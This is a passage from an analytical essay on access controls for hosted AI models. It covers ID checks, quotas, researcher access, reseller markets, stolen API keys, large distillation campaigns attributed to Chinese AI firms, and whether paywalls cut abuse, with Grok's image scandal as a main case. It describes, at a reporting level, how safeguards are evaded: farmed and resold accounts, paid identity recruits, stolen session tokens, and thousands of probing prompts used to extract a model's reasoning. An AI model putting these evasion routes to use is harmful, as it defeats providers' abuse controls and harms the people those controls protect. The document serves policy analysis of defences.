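| ID scan that the checking company keeps | Potentially the user's name, face and document details | Usually, unless the user has another convincing ID |
| Age check that deletes the documents | Whether the user passed | No |
| Digital proof of age | That the user is over 18 | No |
| Proof of personhood | A pseudonym that works only with this provider | Yes, unless the user borrows or buys another person's credential |

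People could sell proof-of-personhood credentials, much as they now sell phone verifications. The issuer still has to tell people apart, usually by checking documents, so it may hold sensitive records, and people without documents may not get a credential. A mistaken ban also becomes more serious, because the user cannot open a new account.

These proofs answer the privacy objection well when a provider wants to enforce an age limit or one free trial per person. They help much less with vetted access. A provider that lets someone use a model for hacking wants to know who employs them, whether they have permission to test a system, and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, none of which it can learn from a pseudonym.

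### People who cannot pass the checks

A small failure rate can affect a lot of people. If a check excluded only 1% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, ten million people would lose access. Some would be abusers, but others would be people with no bank card, an expired passport or a broken phone camera.

Mistakes can also come from another company's records. New laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the results with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude app blocks anyone whose Apple or Google account lists them as under 18. An adult whose parents entered the wrong birth date years ago could therefore lose access to Claude.

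Anthropic lets other organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, which may include age checks, filters and monitoring. A 16-year-old might therefore still use Claude through a tutoring app. But this depends on someone building a suitable product, and it gives another company a record of what the teenager asks.

Adults who cannot pass a check can often still use a more basic tier, such as ChatGPT without a login. But OpenAI blocks more topics there, so people without identity documents may find it harder to get an answer on a sensitive subject than those with a passport and a credit card.

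Limits on what users may do with a model can exclude people too. Kembery and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, which can improve a model's performance in languages with little training text. If a provider reserves fine-tuning for a few customers, speakers of those languages may have a poor tool even though they can open an account.

Providers could accept several kinds of proof, so that a university, library or employer could vouch for someone who has no card. But an abuser will choose whichever is easiest to fake. If a false ID costs $15 and a false letter from a library costs $1, accepting both lowers the price of a fake account to $1. To counter this, a provider could give people who use the proof that is cheaper to fake a smaller allowance at first, and raise it as they build up a record of ordinary use.

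None of this helps people in countries where a provider does not offer its service, even if they have a payment card, a passport and a good reason to use the tool.

### What outside researchers need

Safeguards can hinder people who look for faults in AI models and other software, and people responding to a break-in, such as Hugging Face's staff. Safeguards can also influence which models researchers study. Yu and colleagues chose a Chinese model partly to avoid interruptions, so their trial is a less direct guide to how much the leading American models help security testers.

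Quotas also make it hard for researchers to study rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. A researcher would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 100 conversations a day, that would take 300 days, and the provider might well have replaced the model by then. With 30 accounts it would take ten days, but 30 accounts sending similar questions look just like account farming or distillation. Paying for the API avoids the quota, but the API may not have the same filters as the free app, so it is a poor way to study what free users see.

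Automated monitoring may also mistake a study for abuse. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that Anthropic's new ban covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". A psychologist who insults a model hundreds of times to see whether its advice gets worse has a purpose, but the conversations may not show it.

Kembery and colleagues add that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now is the best time for outsiders to learn how to test them, and delay could leave everyone less prepared. Outsiders can also check the industry's claims. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, which will require continued access to new models.

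AI companies reply that they have programmes for researchers. OpenAI offers free seats to academic laboratories and trusted access to defenders, and Anthropic invited outsiders to try to get past Fable's safeguards. These programmes can give researchers more than an ordinary account. But the company chooses who takes part and can end their access, so a researcher may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. A special account also doesn't help much in studying how the company treats ordinary customers, such as whether it bans people unfairly.

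A company could instead promise not to ban or sue researchers who break its rules in good faith, as some software companies do for people who report security flaws. This would protect researchers the company had not chosen. But abusers would soon claim to be researchers, and someone would have to tell the two apart. An independent body, such as a university ethics board, could do this by approving a study and confirming who is running it. The company would then no longer choose the researchers, but this would not help researchers who don't belong to a university.

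## How abusers get hosted access: fake accounts, stolen keys and resale

Abusers already pose as researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people opening fraudulent accounts most often exploited its offers for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. A successful application gives far more free use than an ordinary account, and asking much of students or new companies would defeat the purpose of the offer.

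Abusers also open ordinary accounts in bulk, steal other people's accounts, or buy access from someone who has done either. Buyers don't have to pass the provider's checks, so a check that stops most amateurs may not stop one who can spend a few dollars.

### A trade of specialists

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the market for Claude among Chinese developers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries. Most people in the market do only part of the work. Some open accounts in bulk or buy them. Others supply phone codes, payment cards or foreign internet connections, and a few study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection changes. A reseller buys accounts from these suppliers, passes its customers' requests to Claude through them, and replaces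 the accounts that Anthropic bans.

Qian expects that if Anthropic shuts down one reseller, another will replace it within hours, because the account sellers still have stock and the customers still want service. Her account draws partly on informal conversations and online discussion, so it is a better guide to how the trade works than to its size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists and other scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

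Suppliers can get past even government ID checks by paying other people to complete them. According to Qian, some send agents to poorer countries to find recruits. She gives no price for these checks, but reports that iris scans made for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, sold for under $30. A verified Claude account may cost more. Criminals could also reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

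### Farmed accounts and promotional credit

Okta reported 105,000 attempts to sign up to an AI video company from 251 network addresses, which is among the clearest public examples of automated account farming. Okta's technical report dates the attempts from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) puts them in "a one-month period this year". The 2023 date may be a typing error for 1 June 2026, but neither page explains the difference.

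Which defence would have worked depends on the period the attempts cover. If they all came within one month, they averaged about 3,500 a day, or 14 a day from each address, and a limit of five sign-ups per address per day would have stopped most of them. If they were spread evenly over three years, each address made only one attempt every three days, and the same limit would have stopped none. Okta counted attempts, not the accounts the bots obtained.

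Besides criminals, two hacking groups with links to China have shown interest in these methods, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). One tried to use a public program that automatically opens paid AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Google recorded only the attempt, so the group may not have obtained any accounts. The other, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google thinks such methods help attackers avoid paying and keep working when a provider bans an account.

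Using pooling software is weak evidence of abuse. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that resellers mostly run open-source programs that companies can also use legitimately to spread their requests across several API keys. A provider that banned everyone who used these programs would lose honest customers.

Larger promotions attract more ambitious fraud. According to Okta, Anthropic offers start-ups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credit, and Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000. A single $100,000 award is worth as much as 1,000 of the $100 Amazon trials discussed earlier, so inventing a company to get one would easily be worth the effort. Okta found a reseller that said it ran on start-up credit. A sample answer on the reseller's website had a label indicating Google's cloud service, but Okta did not see the label in its own tests, so the source of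 the credit is uncertain.

Some cheap access comes from accounts that would pass every check at sign-up. Qian reports that resellers divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because the flat price allows much more use than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose the subscription allows $2,000 of use at API prices. A reseller who sells all of it at 15% of those prices takes in $300, for a profit of $100. Because the reseller uses a real payment card and perhaps a real name, the provider can detect the resale only from how the account behaves.

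Lenhard also found that some resellers send their customers' questions through the support chatbot of an uninvolved company, such as a shop or bank, if the company has not restricted what the chatbot will answer. Others pay for access with stolen cards, or pay with their own cards and then have the bank reverse the charge. The chatbot's owner, the cardholder or the AI provider bears the cost.

### Stolen keys and sessions

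Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking for stolen-key abuse in May 2024, after finding attackers who used stolen cloud logins to reach hosted models, including Claude. It estimated from quotas and prices that, in the worst case, an attacker using a victim's full quota could run up more than $46,000 in charges in a day.

By 2026 there were actual bills for stolen access. Kirk reports that a software architect found a $25,000 charge in April for use he had not authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. At Sysdig's 2024 rate, a thief would take about 22 days to run up a $1 million bill. Kirk does not name the victims or say how long either theft lasted. Two cases chosen for a security company's article also can't show whether the average loss has grown.

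Many thefts begin when someone downloads a pirated or tampered program, often a game, that copies the keys and session tokens stored in their browser. A website gives the browser a session token after login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token can appear to be already logged in, which bypasses the password, any second check and even a passkey, since a passkey protects only the login.

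On 2 August 2026, someone released a collection of stolen data on a Telegram channel. Okta's researchers found that it held logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, with thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. The collection is a poor measure of how many AI accounts thieves could use, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services. A stolen Google token might give access to someone's email, to Gemini, or to both. Unlike session tokens, which eventually expire, API keys usually work until their owners cancel them.

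A company can also lose its keys through a supplier. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in late March 2026 a criminal group put code that steals passwords and keys into LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to several AI providers. Google thought this could expose a considerable number of AI keys but gave no count. Anthropic describes a case in which data thieves stole AI keys from their victim's software suppliers, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

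Stolen accounts are a particular problem for providers that rely on an account's record. A customer may have spent months earning a higher limit through regular payment and lawful use, and a thief gets that limit immediately. The thief also benefits from any identity check the victim passed.

Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by capping its monthly spending and restricting it to their own network addresses. Okta also wants providers to replace permanent keys with tokens that soon expire. That works well when only the token leaks, but the customer's software still needs a lasting secret to request new tokens, and a thief who steals that secret can request them too.

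### Who buys from resellers

Low prices attract many buyers. Okta found discounts of 70–90% on subscriptions. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user describes dozens of services on the shopping site Taobao that charge 10–20% of the official price. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers, and most of them seem to want help with ordinary programming. Some may not know they are breaking rules, because many resellers' websites look professional.

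Others buy access because they cannot get it directly. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Claude users in China often complain of sudden suspensions, and that this enforcement has fuelled an underground market. A person who has lost two or three accounts may let a reseller deal with the problem. Tighter enforcement can therefore bring resellers more customers while raising their costs.

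The English-language resellers that Okta examined were small. A configuration mistake at one revealed 881 registered users, and a second had fewer than 1,000. Okta believes the Chinese-language trade is much larger, but nobody has published a reliable count of its customers.

Resale also offers anonymity, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the person behind the request. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 customers who each send 50 requests a day, and it spreads the requests evenly over 100 accounts. Each account then sends 500 requests a day. A customer planning an attack contributes, on average, one request to each account every two days. A reviewer who read one account's whole history would find mostly unrelated work, and most of the dangerous questions would be in the other 99 accounts.

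Anthropic found a reseller's account of this kind, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's logins passed through servers that a banned account farm also used. Such links can help a provider find the reseller, but not identify the customers.

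Fraudsters use resellers to get access to AI models at high volume. According to Anthropic, a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps used resold access to run 4,700 invented personalities, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. The studio lost its accounts when Anthropic discovered the scheme, after the apps had deceived thousands of people.

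Buyers give up some privacy, because a reseller can read and keep everything that passes through its server. It can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers, and make their real profit by selling those customers' conversations as training data. She could not verify how common this was.

Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought conversations with Claude from outside vendors. It also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations. Part of Anthropic's evidence is that the service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That looks odd for a subsidiary, but it does not prove the motive, since customers may have wanted the American models.

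If a reseller can sell an answer to a customer and then sell the conversation to a developer, it may profit from farming accounts that would otherwise cost too much to create. The developer doesn't need an account, so the AI provider's quotas and ID checks don't apply to it.

### The distillation campaigns

According to Anthropic, the largest known users of fraudulent accounts are other AI companies. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests made to collect training data with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during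 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The later figures are much larger. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million exchanges with its models through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

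If both figures are complete, at least 122 million of those exchanges took place after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier average of 640,000. Either the campaign grew sharply around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or the company later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, but Anthropic has not said which.

The September report also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. It attributes 3.4 million to Zhipu, which does business abroad as Z.ai, and more than 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges, about four-fifths of them from Alibaba.

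Anthropic believes that Alibaba sent Claude a set of Alibaba's own training questions, with a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek instead forwarded requests from their own customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model, and kept Claude's replies. This method is harder to detect from the wording of the requests, because thousands of real people wrote them for their own purposes.

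Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered free use of one of its own models, and then extended the offer, partly to collect programmers' conversations that it could replay through Claude to produce training data. Most of the copying in Xiaomi's campaign started as this free trial was ending. The timing fits Anthropic's theory, but Xiaomi could also have run an ordinary promotion and only later thought of a use for the conversations.

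### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Its February announcement presented the campaigns as a further reason for those limits. Anthropic also holds the records, so outsiders cannot check how it counted the exchanges or decided who was behind them. In February it said it had traced the campaigns using network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It added that, for some campaigns, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

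Other American sources make similar accusations. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation in February, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. In written testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood cited an OpenAI memo that accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google also compete with the companies concerned, so they are not neutral either.

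On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies and described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. This overlap strengthens the case that copying took place, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies, and the overlap doesn't confirm Anthropic's exact totals.

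Public replies have come mainly from Chinese officials and commentators. China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy dismissed them as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but its complaint is about secret copying through false accounts, which Tian's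 defence of the technique does not address.

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's own internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had let sensitive user data reach Claude. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly, and the regulator had not decided on any penalty. The investigation is about leaked data, not copying, and it may find nothing. But it suggests that Chinese officials thought requests meant for Chinese models might have gone to an American one.

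### What a quota could have stopped

Anthropic's figures can also be used to roughly test quotas. Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts, and then by the number of days, gives the average daily load per account.

| Activity, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Length | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
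| Zhipu's extraction of Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi's replayed conversations | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account sending 860 requests a day would stand out among people who chat with Claude, but perhaps not among programmers, whose AI agents can send dozens of requests for a single task. It would also be far below API limits. Under Anthropic's Start-tier limits for Claude Fable 5.2, one account could get 860 answers of 500 tokens each in a little over four minutes. Alibaba used older Claude models, which may have had different limits, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

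A daily quota would have to be much tighter to make a difference. The next table shows how many accounts a copier would need at several quotas if it used each account's full quota.

| Daily quota per account | Accounts needed for 3 million exchanges a day | Accounts needed for 30,000 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 20 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

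A quota of 20 exchanges per account a day would have forced Alibaba to find about 43 times as many accounts for its busiest day, raising its costs and giving Anthropic many more chances to notice a shared card or address. It would also have made Claude useless for most professional programming. Even a quota of six a day, which a student could easily use up in a morning, would barely have slowed Moonshot, because it already had 5,380 accounts and needed only 30,000 exchanges a day for the activity in the table.

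Some accounts may have been busier than the averages in the table suggest. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts were probably not all active for the full 45 days, since Anthropic was banning some of them. If each had lasted five days, it would have handled about 230 exchanges a day instead of 26. Moonshot's ten days account for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it from May to July. If the same 5,380 accounts had carried all 23 million, each would have averaged about 46 a day and exceeded a strict quota. Resellers may also have used some of these accounts for other customers, which would raise their daily use further.

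A copier can also use its accounts to test safeguards. Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. At 50 attempts per account, the test would have needed about 240 accounts. One successful method was worth far more than the accounts used to find it, because the developer could reuse it until Anthropic noticed.

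Banning a whole pool of accounts may not stop a copier that keeps spare accounts. Alibaba's first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on throwaway email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the companies were buying from the same resellers.

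Anthropic can now demand identity verification when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Replacing Moonshot's 5,380 accounts with verified ones would cost about $160,000 at $30 per identity, the price Qian gives for iris scans, or just over $1 million at $200. Either total might deter a small reseller, but a large AI company could pay it if the accounts lasted long enough. If Anthropic banned them all every week, replacing them at the higher price would cost about $56 million a year, and buying finished conversations from someone else could then be cheaper.

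## Whether paywalls and stricter tiers have reduced abuse

If replacing banned accounts costs enough, some abusers should give up. This is hard to test because companies tend to change their access terms during a scandal, along with several other measures, and rarely publish counts of abuse from before and after. Four changes, three that made access harder and one that made it easier, have enough of a public record to examine.

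### Voice cloning and free images in 2023

ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, at first let anonymous users clone voices for free. In early 2023, people used the tool to fake recordings of celebrities, including one in which the actress Emma Watson seemed to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The company reported "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". According to Fortune (2023), one of its first steps was to restrict cloning to users who gave payment information. A 1 February update to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) mentions additional safeguards.

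ElevenLabs blamed free anonymous accounts for the malicious recordings. It conceded in PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse", but expected one to make users less anonymous. It was also tracking and banning accounts that made harmful recordings, so any fall in abuse may not be due to the paywall alone.

ElevenLabs gave no figures on whether abuse fell, so the only evidence is later examples. In May 2023 the security company Recorded Future warned that criminals were using voice cloning to defeat voice-based login checks and make scams more convincing, and named ElevenLabs as one of the most popular services. In January 2024 someone used ElevenLabs' tools in a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden. The company then banned clones of political candidates' voices, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found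 the ban easy to get around.

These examples show that a paywall did not end the abuse, though it could still have fallen a lot. Paying a few dollars and giving a card number may put off someone who wants to share a crude joke, but the price will hardly matter to a fraudster who hopes to empty a bank account.

The image generator Midjourney ended its free trials in the last week of March 2023. Its chief executive, David Holz, blamed "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images", and suspected that a viral how-to video in China had prompted them. TechBriefly (2023) quoted him as saying that the throwaway accounts, combined with a temporary chip shortage, were bringing down the service for paying users. Midjourney briefly restored the trials with new protections, then withdrew them again because the protections "didn't seem to be sufficient", as Holz told users in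 a post reproduced by Gizmodo.

Ending a free trial stops people from farming it, but it is unclear what the people with throwaway accounts did next. Some may have paid, and others may have moved to a rival. It is also unclear how much of the overload was due to them and how much to the chip shortage.

The Hindu noted that fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a stylish white jacket had gone viral around the same time, and some people assumed that Midjourney was reacting to them. Holz denied it. Before the 2024 presidential election, however, the Associated Press reported in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that the company had started refusing to draw either man, so charging for images had evidently not settled its worries about political fakes.

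### ChatGPT without an account

OpenAI loosened access to ChatGPT on 1 April 2024, when it began letting people use it without signing up. More than 100 million people a week were using the service at the time. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is now available to everyone without an account* (2024) pointed out that the change meant people could misuse the chatbot without identifying themselves.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced the stricter topic filters described earlier and said it would monitor how these visitors used the service. Willison noted that the visitors also got an older model, GPT-3.5. The stricter filters could therefore have offset any increase in abuse from anonymity, and OpenAI has published no figures that would separate the two effects.

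OpenAI still offered use without an account more than two years later, which suggests it found the abuse tolerable. But a company may tolerate abuse because it is rare, because it does little damage or because the feature attracts customers.

### What happened when Grok's images went behind a paywall

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok's public account on X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. The feature was free, with daily limits.

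On 31 December Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and thousands of users began asking Grok to undress other people. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The daily limits did little to contain this 14-fold rise.

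On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical limits to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using that account to depict real people in revealing clothing. In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Kapoor (2026) linked the new limits to the global backlash.

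Several groups counted the images independently. Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 of them in *Grok Unleashed* for the research organisation AI Forensics, which repeated the measurement two weeks later in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took its own sample of 20,000. After both restrictions were in force, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had produced an image, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*.

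| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | Bouchaud | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| 1 to 7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
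| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one | About 3% |

The figures of 65% and 3% in the last column come from different counting methods, so they do not show a fall. The centre counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, including pictures that nobody had altered against the subject's wishes. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, and a person checked every case that their software flagged. TechSpot (2026) reported another count, which put the sexualised share at 85%.

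The most serious estimate, for sexualised images that appear to show children, is also among the least precise. The centre found 101 such images in its sample. Scaling that up to its total of 4.6 million images gives the estimate of about 23,000 reported by The Decoder. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could widen it. A paywall on new images does not remove those already published, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January.

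### Did the paywall cause the fall?

The best comparison comes from AI Forensics, which measured the same thing before and after the paywall. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to less than 10%. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images of all kinds. News coverage carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit fakes within about a day.

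Price alone is unlikely to explain why the share of images showing minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%. A paywall that put off all users equally would cut the number of images but leave the share unchanged. To cause this drop, it would have had to discourage requests for minimal attire far more than other requests. If half of the other requests disappeared, for example, about 95% of the requests for minimal attire would have had to disappear too. AI Forensics concluded that X had introduced some safeguards, and its second measurement overlapped with the announcement of the technical limits.

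The paywall may still have contributed to the change in the share. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* that only people who had given X full account and payment details could now use the feature. Someone willing to pay for a subscription to make cartoons might hesitate to digitally undress a neighbour under a name that the police could trace. The share may also have changed because people tired of a joke that had spread across X over New Year.

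Governments were pressuring X and its users throughout that period. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that India ordered X to punish offending users and that Indonesia blocked Grok. An Indian user who stopped on 9 January may have done so to avoid the subscription fee or to avoid the authorities.

The European Commission also opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. That week, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in October 2026.

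Whatever caused the fall, some paying users carried on. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases in their sample, spread over all five weeks, from 839 users, or 4.2% of the people who had asked for images. Many requested a series of smaller changes to clothing or pose, each of which a filter might let through, instead of asking for nudity outright. Only 57 of the requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

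Requiring payment gives a company a better means of enforcement, but the company still has to act against abusive users. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each in the sample alone. They were presumably subscribers, so X should have had their payment details and could have made bans harder to evade. Repeat offenders nevertheless made up a substantial share of the cases throughout the study.

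*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes victims and lawmakers who objected to the paywall on principle, calling it "insulting" and "not effective". According to an independent audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, X had made money from the feature without dealing with the risk. That objection is strongest for the six days when subscribers could still do what X had just stopped others from doing, and weaker after 14 January, when X at least tried to stop everyone.

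### Where people could go instead

X had restricted only one way of reaching Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still made pictures without a subscription. According to Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026), The Verge found that any user could still reach the image-editing tools on X by another route. Later in January, AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than its X account, including full nudity.

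This made it easy for users to move from X to the app, but the move would make a difference to victims. Grok's account on X had made and published an image in one step. Someone using the app has to save the picture and post it somewhere, which takes extra effort and gives them a moment to reconsider. Outside researchers also can't see abuse in the app. The table counts only public posts, so if users had moved to the app, the counts would fall even if the total number of images stayed the same.

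Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*) collected 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people from an anonymous forum between 27 January and 8 March, shortly after X restricted Grok. One family of open-weight models accounted for 42% of the fully synthetic images, and a single open-weight model for two-thirds of the videos. The collection doesn't cover an earlier period, so it cannot show whether anyone moved to the forum from X. It does show that a large trade in such images relied mainly on open-weight models, which no hosted provider could put behind a paywall.

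Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure displacement directly. They looked at three deepfake pornography websites after another leading one closed in May 2025. A week before the closure, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent.

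They needed to estimate what would have happened on those sites without the law and the closure, and used a method called synthetic control:

1. They counted weekly posts in each site's section for AI-generated or faked images, and in its other pornographic sections.
2. They found a weighted mix of the other sections that closely followed the fake-image section before the law passed.
3. They used the same mix to predict the fake-image section afterwards, and treated the gap between prediction and reality as the effect.
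4. They repeated the exercise on each of the other sections, where the law should have had little effect, to see how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

On one site, the fake-image section received about 737 more posts a week than predicted, and this gap stood out more than the gap in any of the 26 comparison sections. A request board on another site received about 3,294 more. On the third site, images labelled as AI-generated increased, but there was no clear change in two related categories.

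The researchers concluded that the abuse had moved rather than shrunk, but part of the increase may have another cause. The closed website had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its users would have had to become several times more active to account for the growth elsewhere. Image generators were also improving in 2025, which would have increased posts of AI-generated images without affecting ordinary pornography, so the comparison sections cannot correct for it. On the first site, the increase also began more than a month before the law passed.

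The study therefore gives good evidence that abuse on those sites did not fall, and weaker evidence that it had come from the closed site. It also covers sites where people share images, not the tools they use to make them. Putting a tool behind a paywall might reduce abuse more, particularly by people who lack the skill to run a model themselves.

### Misuse by model tier

Comparing misuse across models is another way to test whether stricter access reduces abuse. Anthropic's September report on misuse covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons and distillation. The people involved used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable, its strongest public model, or Mythos, the version for vetted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance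 and weapons* (2026) also mentions that the White House has claimed the Chinese developer Moonshot distilled Fable.

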